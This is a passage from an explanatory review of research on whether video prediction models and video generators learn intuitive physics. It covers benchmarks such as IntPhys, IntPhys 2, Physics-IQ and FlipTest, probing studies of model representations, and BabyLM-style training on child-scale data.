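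A network that has learned to predict video well makes a larger error when the noise suddenly changes, as the team saw in its own model. A network with random weights predicts nothing useful, so the change doesn't help it. This is probably why the comparison with random networks did not reveal the problem.

The team then repaired the impossible videos by copying in pixels from the possible ones wherever the two were within three brightness levels of each other. This removed the change in noise and left the physical event. They tested several versions of V-JEPA 2 and their own model, AVJ-WM, which had learned to predict the next half-second of images and sound from about 100,000 hours of video.

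| Model | Original IntPhys (% correct) | Repaired (% correct) | Repaired: appearing or vanishing | Repaired: changing shape | Repaired: jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 0.3 billion weights | 70.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 51.8 | 64.0 |
| V-JEPA 2, 0.6 billion weights | 87.3 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 52.6 | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2, 1 billion weights | 64.3 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 53.9 | 73.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 73.6 |
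| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 81.6 |

The model behind the 98% result is not in the table because the team did not test it on the repaired videos. One of its earlier results looks suspicious in hindsight. When it compared the average surprise of paired test videos, it was wrong less than 1% of the time, even about objects that jumped while hidden. People were wrong about 40% of those pairs. A splice detector would also score that well on events that people can barely follow. The tests with 128 hours of video and with 115 million weights also used the original IntPhys, so it is unclear whether their results would hold on the repaired videos.

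The repaired scores are still clearly better than guessing, which would score within about one percentage point of 50%. The best models are good at detecting jumps, moderately good at detecting that an object has appeared or vanished, and poor at detecting a change of shape. People's ratings of the original videos separated about 81% of the pairs, so the best model is roughly ten points behind people.

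InfLevel's scenes are filmed, so they can't have this rendering fault. V-JEPA 2.1 was right on 81% of InfLevel's continuity pairs, which is probably the best remaining evidence that these models expect hidden objects to persist. However, V-JEPA 2 with 1 billion weights scored only 45% on the same pairs, so either the ability is fragile or the score measures it poorly.

### Realistic scenes and a moving camera

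IntPhys had become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones even before anyone noticed the splice. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, made using a video-game engine, with realistic lighting and detailed backgrounds. In every scene, something goes out of sight, either behind an obstacle or because the camera turns away. The test covers permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties.

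The videos come in sets of four, as in the original. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way. In the two possible videos, the ball hits the brick and changes course, or carries straight on when there is no brick. In the two impossible videos, it carries straight on despite the brick, or swerves when there is no brick. A model that is simply worse at predicting swerving balls will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong.

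People first watched ten videos of possible events, then rated others from "completely implausible" to "very plausible". Three people rated each video, and their majority verdict was right 96% of the time. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, the highest of the eight models tested, and the original V-JEPA scored 53.8%.

Even 57.5% may overstate V-JEPA 2's ability, because it is the best result from about a dozen settings. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% when tested once, with the best settings, on a separate set of scenes. Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose their settings on a small practice set and got 53.8% from a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size, which is within the range expected from guessing on 506 pairs. More video doesn't seem to help much. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports 52% for V-JEPA 2, and between 50% and 54% for three models trained on only a few hundred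 hours of distinct video.

Part of the difficulty is memory. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in earlier benchmarks, and a model that handles 16 frames at a time may no longer have the object in its context when it should reappear. The model could then fail even if it had learned that objects are solid. But a lack of memory doesn't explain why models that do well on simpler hidden events are so close to guessing on the easiest scenes in IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 scored 54%.

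Language models that can watch video have since overtaken models that learn only by watching. In 2025 GPT-4o scored 53.8% on IntPhys 2, but Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, which had to judge videos one at a time. Those scores are from the AI Dashboard, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* says tests leading models directly on the same tasks. The answers to the benchmark's main set are public, so some of the gain could come from training on them. Even so, the newer scores reverse the 2025 results, in which language models were near chance and learning by watching seemed the better way to acquire intuitive physics.

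### Is the surprise about the event?

Two videos with matching noise can still differ in ways that have little to do with physics. An object that jumps instantly from one place to another breaks a law of nature, but such movement also almost never occurs in ordinary video. A model could predict it poorly because it is rare, without knowing anything about objects.

In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by turning videos from GRASP and IntPhys upside down, mirroring them and playing them backwards. All three changes keep the low-level statistics of motion. Mirroring also leaves the physics intact, but turning a video upside down can make a ball fall upwards, which is impossible, and many events are also impossible in reverse.

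On GRASP, V-JEPA behaved as a system that understood gravity and inertia would. Its surprise rose when videos were upside down or reversed, but not when they were mirrored. On IntPhys, its surprise rose only for mirrored videos, which is hard to explain, particularly because its training had included randomly mirrored clips. Reversal may be a weak test in some IntPhys scenes, since a reversed video of a ball rolling steadily to the left looks much like a ball rolling to the right, but that doesn't explain the results for upside-down or mirrored videos. The results come from a conference poster whose abstract gives no effect sizes, so they are a reason to be cautious about claiming that V-JEPA learned what to expect of objects, but they don't refute that claim.

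Another possibility is that the extra prediction error comes from parts of the picture that don't show the impossible event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Yanbin Xu and Ming Bo Cai marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible by finding the patches where the object looks different from its counterpart in the possible video. They then compared the usual score, which averages over the whole picture, with one that used only the marked patches.

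They applied both scores to 150 pairs of PLATO's test videos, using an early checkpoint of a V-JEPA model trained on young children's head-camera recordings.

| | Whole picture right | Whole picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked patches right | 47 | 24 |
| Marked patches wrong | 19 | 60 |

The verdict changed on 43 of the 150 pairs (28.7%). In one pair, the impossible event raised the error where it happened, but lower errors elsewhere outweighed this, so the overall score was wrong. In another, the model made a smaller error on the impossible event and got the pair right only because of the background.

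The figure is weaker evidence against V-JEPA than it may seem, because two nearly random scores will often disagree. This model was right on 66 pairs by the usual score and 71 by the local one, both slightly worse than guessing. At the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, though accuracy was still around 50%.

Among better models, the local score was sometimes higher than the usual score and sometimes lower. The largest V-JEPA's accuracy on continuity rose from about 68% to 73% when Xu and Cai used only the marked patches. A smaller model trained on other recordings from children fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success had come from somewhere other than the impossible event. On the usual scores alone, the smaller model would have seemed to understand continuity better than V-JEPA.

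### A ball that stops and a ball that falls

Neither study establishes what a surprise score does respond to. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same movement is sometimes possible and sometimes impossible.

A ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening in it. After 12 frames, while the ball is still falling, the video continues in one of two ways. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. If the platform is solid, stopping is normal and falling through is impossible. Over the opening, the reverse is true.

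V-JEPA 2 takes the 12 opening frames as input and predicts the representations of the next 36. In each setting, both continuations follow the same opening frames, so the prediction is the same for both. Comparing its error against each continuation shows which outcome it is closer to. If the prediction reflects the platform, it should be closer to the object stopping when the platform is solid and closer to the object falling when there is an opening.

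Across 256 versions of the scene, the average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to hold it up. Over the opening, the ball that hung in mid-air had the higher surprise score, which looks like physical understanding. But on the solid platform, the ball that landed normally also had a higher score than the one that passed straight through.

One likely reason is that a ball that keeps moving is easier to predict than one that suddenly stops. Another possible reason is that a falling ball can drop out of sight, leaving less to predict. Neither explanation requires the model to know what a platform does.

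Hristov and colleagues also tried using the score as an alarm. They chose a threshold on 24 other versions of the scene and counted every video above it as impossible. Averaged over both kinds of error, the alarm was right 54% of the time, and it went off for about 69% of the possible videos, including every ball that landed normally. These figures imply roughly the following rates:

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
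|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible; alarm in 100% | Impossible; alarm in about 54% |
| Opening | Impossible; alarm in about 99% | Possible; alarm in about 38% |

The difference between 54% and 38% is weak evidence that falling through a platform violated V-JEPA 2's expectations slightly more than falling through an opening did. But the two scenes also differ in their shadows and in what the platform hides, which could produce the same difference.

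V-JEPA 2 would have appeared to expect that objects don't stop in mid-air if the test had included only the opening, and to expect the opposite of what objects really do if it had included only the platform. A pairwise score over both settings is near 50%, which is the right result. Averages still need to be checked setting by setting, because 75% overall could mean 75% in every setting, or 100% in some and 50% in others.

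Changes that don't affect the physics can also change the score. In videos of colliding objects, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered V-JEPA 2's error. Replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised the error, even though nothing in such a clip changes. The repeated-frame result is more ambiguous than the colour result, because a clip that freezes a ball in mid-air does show something physically impossible.

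### Matching what happens with how it sounds

All these tests use silent video, whereas a baby who pushes a cup off a table also hears it land. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built IntPhys-X to test whether models can connect sight and sound. Each question gives either a sound clip or a silent video, plus two clips of the other kind, only one of which comes from the same event. For example, a model might get the sound of a drum and two silent videos, one showing two strikes and the other three. The model needs both sight and sound to answer, so it can't succeed just by picking out a video that looks odd.

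The first five tasks are about the number of events, their timing, the size and material of objects, and where a sound comes from. In the other three, a model first watches a demonstration that links unfamiliar sounds to actions. In the hardest of these, it then hears a series of cup movements and must work out which cup the ball ends up under.

The table compares people with three models. JEP-AV, a relative of V-JEPA that learns from sight and sound together, picks the option whose representation is most similar to that of the question. AVJ-WM, which builds on JEP-AV, picks the option that most reduces its prediction error, a kind of surprise score. Gemini 4 Argon answers in words.

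| Task (simulated / real clips) | People (% correct) | JEP-AV (% correct) | AVJ-WM (% correct) | Gemini 4 Argon (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 99 / 99 | 74 / 77 | 48 / 81 | 56 / 78 |
| Timing | 95 / 95 | 84 / 78 | 44 / 88 | 55 / 76 |
| Size | 90 / 91 | 51 / 63 | 50 / 50 | 66 / 70 |
| Material | 97 / 94 | 46 / 67 | 52 / 58 | 59 / 79 |
| Location (simulated only) | 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
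| Repeat a sequence of lights and sounds | 90 | – | 55 | 66 |
| Follow characters on a grid | 85 | – | 50 | 61 |
| Follow a ball under moving cups | 84 | – | 51 | 51 |

AVJ-WM's prediction errors gave the best results of any model on the number and timing of real events. Learning to predict video with sound evidently taught it when an impact should make a noise. But it did no better than guessing on simulated clips, which look unlike its training videos, though people found them as easy as the real ones. It also learned little about how size and material affect sound.

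Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on material, but its score fell from 79% on real clips to 59% on simulated clips that differ only in the material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suggest that such models recognise an object and recall how it usually sounds, instead of working out the material from what they see and hear. Some of the models receive only a few frames per second. People's score on the timing of simulated events fell from 95% to 72% when they saw two frames per second, so part of the models' trouble with timing may come from the low frame rate.

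No model beat chance on the moving cups task, which requires tracking a hidden object through several steps. Such tracking is much closer to what people mean by object permanence than noticing that something has vanished. The models had to learn a new code of sounds first, so their failure doesn't prove that they can't track hidden objects. But Gemini had learned enough of such codes to beat chance on the two easier tasks, which require only matching or counting single sounds.

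### How much a surprise score can establish

A higher score for the impossible video shows that something in it was harder for the model to predict. If the two videos are well matched, the physical event is a good candidate, but the videos in IntPhys were matched with unusual care and the splice still went unnoticed for years. The evidence that the model is responding to the physical event is much stronger if the impossible video still scores higher after a change of colour, if its score rises where the event happens, and if the difference reverses when the same movement becomes physically possible. No video model has yet passed all of these tests together.

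A model with a low score may still have learned something about physics. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations of IntPhys 2 videos, and it separated possible from impossible events 58% of the time in scenes it hadn't trained on. The same method scored 49% with a network trained on pixels and 50% with basic statistics of colour and movement. V-JEPA 2's representations therefore contain a little information about whether events are possible, which its prediction error may not reflect.

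Scores from matched pairs are also weak evidence of whether a model could use its expectations. A household robot sees a single stream of events, so it can't compare a cup that fell with an otherwise identical cup that didn't. It would need to recognise an odd event without that comparison, and a fixed threshold that raises a false alarm whenever a ball lands would be useless for this.

Researchers who study infants had a similar problem with looking times. Their best answer was to see what babies did next, such as dropping the toy that had seemed to float. The closest equivalent for a model is to test whether its predictions change correctly when the circumstances change. Three models that predict the effect of a given action passed a simple version of this test. Hristov and colleagues found that the models' errors rose when the researchers supplied the wrong action, which shows that the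 models use information about causes, though only about their own movements in simple simulated tasks.

The argument against built-in core knowledge is therefore weaker than it looked in early 2025, but it still has some support. Results on the repaired IntPhys and the filmed InfLevel pairs suggest that models that learned from video without outlines of objects have some expectation that things persist and move along continuous paths. There is little sign that they expect objects to be solid, which is one of Spelke's core principles. V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on solidity in GRASP or InfLevel, its successors were near chance on it in IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2 gave a lower surprise score to the ball that went through the platform than to the one that landed.

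## Do video generators predict what will happen, or only draw plausible scenes?

V-JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, so researchers can judge them only indirectly, for example through surprise scores. A video generator's predictions are videos that anyone can watch. Given a picture of a cup at the edge of a table, it produces a clip of a few seconds that shows whether the cup falls.

### How a generator continues a scene

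Most current generators work by removing noise from a compressed video:

1. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress videos and restore them, turns each training video into a much smaller set of numbers.
2. The training program mixes these numbers with random noise in varying proportions. The generator learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real video. If a number is 0.8 in the video and −0.4 in the noise, an equal mix is 0.2, and the right answer is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.
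3. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise. It gives the generator the first frame and usually a text description, moves every number a small step in the predicted direction, and repeats this several dozen times.
4. The autoencoder turns the finished numbers into frames.

A video generator produces a different clip from the same first frame when the noise changes, so a wobbling cup can fall left in one clip and right in another instead of appearing as a blur of both outcomes. But if the first frame determines what will happen, every clip should end the same way.

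Developers hope to use video generators for more than making films. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators for robotics, notes that OpenAI titled its 2024 report on the generator Sora "Video Generation Models as World Simulators". If generators could simulate the world, a robot could test a plan in generated video before moving anything. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes the debate over whether they learn how the world works. Supporters argue that a network can't predict the next frame of juice pouring into water without learning how liquids behave. Sceptics reply that a model can make video look real by copying common patterns, and that it can't tell causes from coincidences just by watching. Text prompts complicate the question further, because an apple in a generated clip may fall only because the prompt said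 it should, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out.

### Copying the nearest example

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in a simulated world simple enough for researchers to know all its laws. The researchers trained generators of a standard design on videos of plain flat shapes that moved and collided. They then tested the generators on new videos within the range of the training data, on new combinations of familiar elements, and on values outside the range.

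Kang and colleagues found that the generators' predictions were essentially perfect within the training range. On new combinations, predictions improved as the models and datasets grew. Outside the range, the generators failed, and scaling up alone did not solve the problem. They seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and then shape. This order suggests that a generator trained only on red balls and blue squares, for example, would treat a blue ball more like a square.

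This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law. It is weaker evidence of how often commercial generators will be wrong, because they train on far more varied video, and few everyday events are completely unlike anything in it.

### Comparing generated clips with real ones

Motamed and colleagues tested video generators on real events with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. It covers 66 scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The team filmed each scenario twice from three angles, which produced 396 eight-second videos. A generator gets either the first three seconds of a video or just the frame at the three-second mark, and has to produce the remaining five seconds.

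The score combines four measures. One divides the area where something moves in both the real and the generated clip by the area where something moves in either. If 60 squares of the picture show motion in both clips and 120 show motion in at least one, the result is 0.5. The other three cover when things move, how much they move, and how far the pixel values differ. Real dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice, so Motamed and colleagues set 100% at the level of agreement between two real takes. The test has no chance level, because a clip can be wrong in countless ways.

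The best of the eight models tested scored 29.5%, and how realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score. Newer models do much better. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its generators for robotics, gives scores of 59.7% when the model starts from three seconds of video and 43.8% when it starts from a single frame. Making several clips and automatically picking the best raised the scores to 63.4% and 48.9%.

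These scores are only a rough guide. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, revised 57.6% of the benchmark's samples after finding problems in it. When they ranked six generators on the revised version, about a quarter of the pairs of models changed order. Even with better samples, a generator would get full credit only for matching the filmed continuation, though several continuations may be physically possible, particularly from a single frame.

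Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by comparing two objects in the same generated clip. If two balls fall from different heights, the ratio of the heights should equal the square of the ratio of the falling times, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. The score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are the quantities that should be equal. A ball that starts four times as high should take twice as long to land. If it takes only 1.5 times as long, F₁ is 4, F₂ is 1.5² = 2.25, and the score is 0.72. None of the six generators averaged more than 0.42 over eight kinds of motion, though all of them scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

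A low score on either test still doesn't show whether a generator failed to account for the fact that decides the outcome or just drew the motion badly. A generator that always shows the whole row of dominoes falling will be right whenever there is no duck.

### Pairs of pictures with opposite futures

In November 2026, Luo, Yu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Google DeepMind published *The Flip Test*, which applies the idea behind Winograd's paired sentences to video. Their benchmark, FlipTest, gives a generator two nearly identical pictures that should lead to opposite outcomes.

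One pair of pictures shows a cube 20 centimetres wide at the edge of a desk. In the first picture, the cube's centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge, so the cube overhangs by 7.1 centimetres and stays where it is. In the second, the centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres past the edge, so the cube overhangs by 12.9 centimetres, tips over and falls. Both pictures have the same prompt, which describes both possible outcomes and includes the fact that the result depends on how far the cube overhangs.

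None of the 11 generators got this pair right. Six made the cube fall both times, and one made it fall only in the wrong picture. Three produced at least one clip in which the outcome was unclear, and the two AI models that judged the clips gave different verdicts on the remaining generator. The benchmark has 15 simulated pairs of this kind, and no generator solved any of them, whereas guessing each outcome at random would have solved about 41 of the 165 attempts.

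FlipTest has three levels, which use 1,680 pictures in total:

1. The first level has 300 pairs from 25 tasks, half simulated and half realistic. A generator solves a pair only if both clips end correctly. Guessing would solve 25%, while always drawing the same ending would solve none.
2. The second level uses groups of four evenly spaced pictures. In the box task, the overhang might be 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of the cube's width. Only the middle step crosses the boundary at 50%, so only there should the ending change. The score is how often the ending changes on the middle step minus how often it changes on the outer ones. Guessing and always drawing the same ending both score zero on average.
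3. The third level uses 30 pictures per scene, most of them close to the boundary. The share of clips that show a fall should jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

The table gives first-level results for six of the generators.

| Generator | Simulated pairs solved (%) | Realistic pairs solved (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 5.3 | 31.3 | 18.3 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 14.3 |
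| Wan2.2 | 3.3 | 24.7 | 14.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 5.3 | 22.0 | 13.7 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 5.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A score below chance mostly means that these generators' endings vary less than coin flips, not that the generators have less information about the outcome. Among pairs where the judges could identify every outcome, the generators drew the same ending twice in 89% of simulated pairs and 72% of realistic ones.

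The published counts for all 11 generators add up to 102 simulated pairs with two different endings. The endings were the right way round in 60 of these, not much better than chance. In realistic pairs with two different endings, they were the right way round in 307 of 362, so the generators do use some of what is in the first frame. They did best on tasks where the two pictures differ in an easily recognised way, such as whether a person is holding the smaller or the larger of two cups. They solved 53% of those pairs, but only 4.5% of those with an object at a table edge.

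On the second level, the generators scored between −7 and +7 percentage points, and no score differed reliably from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the boundary and on 15% of those that didn't. On the third level, the three generators tested drew the event almost equally often on both sides of the boundary, with a difference of at most 6 percentage points. For Gemini 4 Argon, which answered in words, the difference was 62 points.

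### Working out the ending and drawing it

A generator could fail because it doesn't predict how the scene will end or because it can't draw the ending. To separate these, Luo and colleagues rewrote the prompts to state the correct outcome, such as that the box tips over the edge and falls. The share of pairs that Gemini Omni Flash got right rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. A single AI judge marked these clips, whereas the original score required two to agree, but using the same judge alone would have raised the original score on realistic pairs by only about three points.

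The main difficulty is therefore working out the ending. The worry about the apple also seems justified, since the words in the prompt influenced the result far more than the position of the box did. Drawing is a smaller problem, but even when told what to draw, the best generator got about 39% of the simulated pairs wrong.

The pictures contain enough information to work out the ending. Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs. On the third level it was right about 74.2% of single pictures, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy fell to 38% right next to the boundary because its errors there were mostly in one direction. When the researchers had it write programs to measure the picture first, it solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs and was right about more than 99% of the third-level pictures. Letting it run a physics simulation as well changed only 4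 of 761 answers.

This seems to conflict with DominoBench, where exact coordinates barely helped three Claude models. The results probably differ because FlipTest needs much less calculation. Once a model has measured the overhang, it only has to compare it with half the box's width, whereas in a chain reaction it has to work out which of many numbers matters.

Strict marking accounts for only a small part of the low scores. A clip counts as wrong if either judge labels it unclear or if the two judges disagree, which affected 38 of Gemini Omni Flash's 150 simulated pairs. Leaving out all such pairs raises the model's score from 5% to 7% on simulated pairs and from 31% to 34% on realistic ones. The judges also make mistakes. One judge gave the same label as a person for only 79% of 600 sampled clips.

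The label "real" is more misleading, because only 59 of the 300 pictures in that half of the test come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic images whose correct outcome the researchers decided when they made them. Most of the tasks involve rigid objects and a single deciding factor. The generators also start from a still frame, so FlipTest doesn't show how well they continue a movement that has already begun. Although they did poorly at sharp boundaries, they may still be useful elsewhere, as generated clips were for questions about fluids.

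### Physical information inside the generators

A generator might contain information about physics that doesn't show in its videos. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, a study from June, looked for it in three open generators:

1. They compressed a real or simulated test video with the generator's autoencoder.
2. They ran the generator backwards in 100 steps, from the finished video to the noise that would have produced it.
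3. They recorded the activity of each layer along the way.
4. They trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of that activity, to classify the video as possible or impossible.

Probes classified new videos one at a time, and guessing would get 50% right. Probes on the smallest generator, WAN-1.3B, got 81.27% right, averaged over layers and over two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on a V-JEPA 2 model got 71.36% under the same procedure. Probes on the compressed videos alone scored at chance, so the generator's own layers had made the information easy to read. In another experiment, Esmati and colleagues could calculate a simulated ball's starting position almost exactly from the activity inside each of the three generators, and its starting speed nearly as well.

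The 81% probably overstates how much physical information the generators contain. IntPhys's impossible videos have faint splices, discovered five months after the study came out, which a probe trained on labelled IntPhys videos could learn to detect. The probes' accuracy fell from 82% to 57% when the researchers reversed the generator in 20 steps instead of 100, even though the reconstructed video still looked right. The researchers conclude that the physical information depends on following the generator's path precisely, but a probe that relied on the splices might also fail when the reversal is less precise. InfLevel's filmed scenes don't have these splices, and the generators did well there too. On IntPhys 2, however, every model scored only about 55% to 68%, and the generators had no overall advantage.

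In the same month, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) seemed to reach a different conclusion. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, they used probes of different strengths to compare a generator, LTX-Video, with V-JEPA and VideoMAE models. A linear probe receives only the average of a layer's activity over the whole video. An attentive probe is a small network that also learns how different places and moments in the video relate.

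They used stricter measures. On IntPhys 2, a set of four videos counts as correct only if both possible videos get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would pass about 17% of the time. The second test, MVP (Minimal Video Pairs), uses matched pairs, mostly from InfLevel and GRASP. Both videos in a pair must be classified correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) | MVP, linear (%) | MVP, attentive (%) |
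|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48 | 65 | 48 | 95 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 39 | 66 | 48 | 94 |
| VideoMAE | 31 | 74 | 36 | 92 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51 | 59 | 36 | 90 |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 50 | 48 | 50 | 83 |
| Guessing | 17 | 17 | 25 | 25 |

The generator came last on both tests with attentive probes, but with linear probes it came first on MVP and was about level with the best model on IntPhys 2. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes, so the studies' results mostly agree where their methods overlap. Their conclusions about generators differ because they measure different things. A linear probe measures how much information is easy to read, and generators do well on that. The other models seem to contain more information in total, but extracting it takes a stronger probe.

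The differences on IntPhys 2 are also less certain than they look in the table, because the final test had only 51 sets of videos. V-JEPA 2's attentive score varied by about 12 points between training runs.

A strong probe can also learn a lot by itself. Punzo and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 6,000 labelled MVP videos. When they retrained the attentive probes with shuffled labels, the scores fell to chance or below, which rules out memorising. But a probe could still learn a visual shortcut that correlates with the right labels. Shuffling the frames of each video cut LTX-Video's attentive score on MVP by 49 points, so that result depended on the order of events. On IntPhys 2, shuffling the frames made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's score, which is hard to reconcile with a judgement about what happened behind a screen.

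### Recognising an outcome and predicting it

The probing results are compatible with the FlipTest results because the tasks are different. A probe classifies an event as possible or impossible from a video that already shows the outcome. In FlipTest, the generator gets only the first frame and must predict which of two possible events will follow. A box falling and a box staying in place are both ordinary events, and only the box's position makes one of them the wrong ending. A generator could therefore contain good information about which events are impossible and still fail FlipTest.

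The ball's starting speed is a similar case. It is visible in the finished video, so recovering it with a probe doesn't show that the generator could use it to predict the rest of the flight. Esmati and colleagues tested which layers affect what a generator draws by adding noise to one layer at a time. In WAN-1.3B, adding noise to the early layers reduced the videos' plausibility most, according to the probes, although the information was easiest to read in later layers. This may only be because errors introduced in early layers spread further.

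A more direct test would be to apply probes to a generator while it continues FlipTest's pictures. If a probe could detect from the first few steps whether the box should fall, but the generator still drew the wrong ending, the generator would contain a correct prediction that it didn't use. Neither June study ran this test. The evidence so far suggests that generators contain some information about what is physically possible, but not that they compute the right ending and then fail to draw it.

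### Training object permanence directly

Another approach is to train generators on many more examples of the events they get wrong. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) describes 150 kinds of animated scene based on infant research. Ninety involve hidden objects, and sixty involve solid objects that block, support or hit one another. Each kind of scene has 10,000 versions with different colours, lighting and other details, which makes 1.5 million five-second clips, or about 2,080 hours of video. The researchers trained an existing generator, Cosmos3-Nano, on these clips to produce the second half of each clip from the first.

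In one scene, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one. The turntable makes a half turn, so the ball should now be at the back. The newly trained model's video showed the correct cup being lifted. The video from Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, showed the cup now at the front being lifted to reveal a ball.

The test used 300 new clips. Twenty people compared continuations from 14 models, two at a time, without being told which model had made them. The researchers turned 361 of these choices into chess-style ratings with an average of 1,500. The new model came third with 1,680. Two commercial generators tied for first with 1,724, but their 44-point lead over the new model was well within the margin of error. The next-best model that continues a clip directly from its last frame got 1,457, so the new model would be expected to win about 78% of comparisons with it.

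It did better on hidden objects than on contact between objects, ranking first when a moving screen hid stationary objects but eighth on collisions. That fits the V-JEPA models' weakness on solidity, though each model had only about 5 to 14 comparisons per type of scene. The ratings also combine object permanence with natural movement and how well the clip follows the text, so a high rating doesn't guarantee correct physics. Both top-ranked generators let a ball pass through a hole half its width.

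Zhang and colleagues didn't include the original Cosmos3-Nano in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the extra training helped. The exam also uses the same 150 kinds of scene as the training, with new details. Kang and colleagues had found that generators do very well on new cases within the range of their training and badly outside it, so success on familiar kinds of scene doesn't show that the model has learned a general rule about hidden objects. The researchers could have tested for such a rule by leaving some kinds of scene out of the training.

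## Can a network learn what a child learns from what a child sees and hears?

A network trained on 1.5 million animated clips of hidden and colliding objects learns from data that no child gets. To compare networks with children more directly, some researchers limit a network's training data to roughly what a child sees and hears, then test what the network has learned. If the network succeeds, the data must contain enough information for a network of that design to learn what was tested. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have used the data badly, or the data may lack something that the child had.

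### Video from a child's head

SAYCam and BabyView are collections of video from cameras that young children wear on their heads. SAYCam has 472 hours of video with sound from three children, who each wore the camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 2025 version of BabyView has 868 hours of high-resolution video from 34 children, mostly between 5 months and 3 years old, along with measurements of how the camera moved.

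These recordings are small samples of a childhood. Two hours a week is about 3% of the time a small child is awake, and all of BabyView comes to about three months of one child's waking life. The video is also hard to learn from because it blurs when the child turns, hands and furniture block the view, and the same few rooms keep appearing.

### A hundred million words

It is easier to give a network as many words as a child gets. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits each model to 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13, or to 10 million in a smaller contest. The organisers hope to find methods that need less data and models that help explain how people learn language.

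Entrants may choose their own text, but the organisers also supply a collection. Only about 29 million of its 100 million words are speech to children. Most of the rest comes from film subtitles, children's stories and an encyclopedia in simple English, so the collection resembles a child's experience more in the amount of language than in its content. A model may go through its text at most ten times. Models that trained for longer did better in 2024, but Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that repeating every sentence hundreds of times is nothing like what a child experiences.

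The third competition ended in November 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares the new models with baselines that the organisers trained mostly with earlier winners' methods.

| Contest | Best new model (average on language tasks) | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text with pictures | 49.0 | 55.8 |
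| Text with a teacher model | 54.4 | 54.1 |

In the 100-million-word contest, no new model beat the best baseline, GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 and learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. The official winner, a diffusion model, learns to restore text with a varying share of its tokens missing. The winner of the smaller contest also filled in hidden tokens, and its training program chose them according to how hard they were for the model to predict. Many teams tried arranging the text from easy to hard, but changes to the network or its training task worked better.

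The choice of method can make up for a tenfold difference in data. A plain GPT-2 network trained on 100 million words averaged 55.4, below the scores of several models trained on 10 million. The organisers call it a naive baseline, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

The models do best at grammar. On BLiMP, the test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, some of them perform comparably to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A network can evidently learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child meets. We can therefore infer little from Pythia-160m's 300 billion training tokens about how many words it takes to learn grammar.

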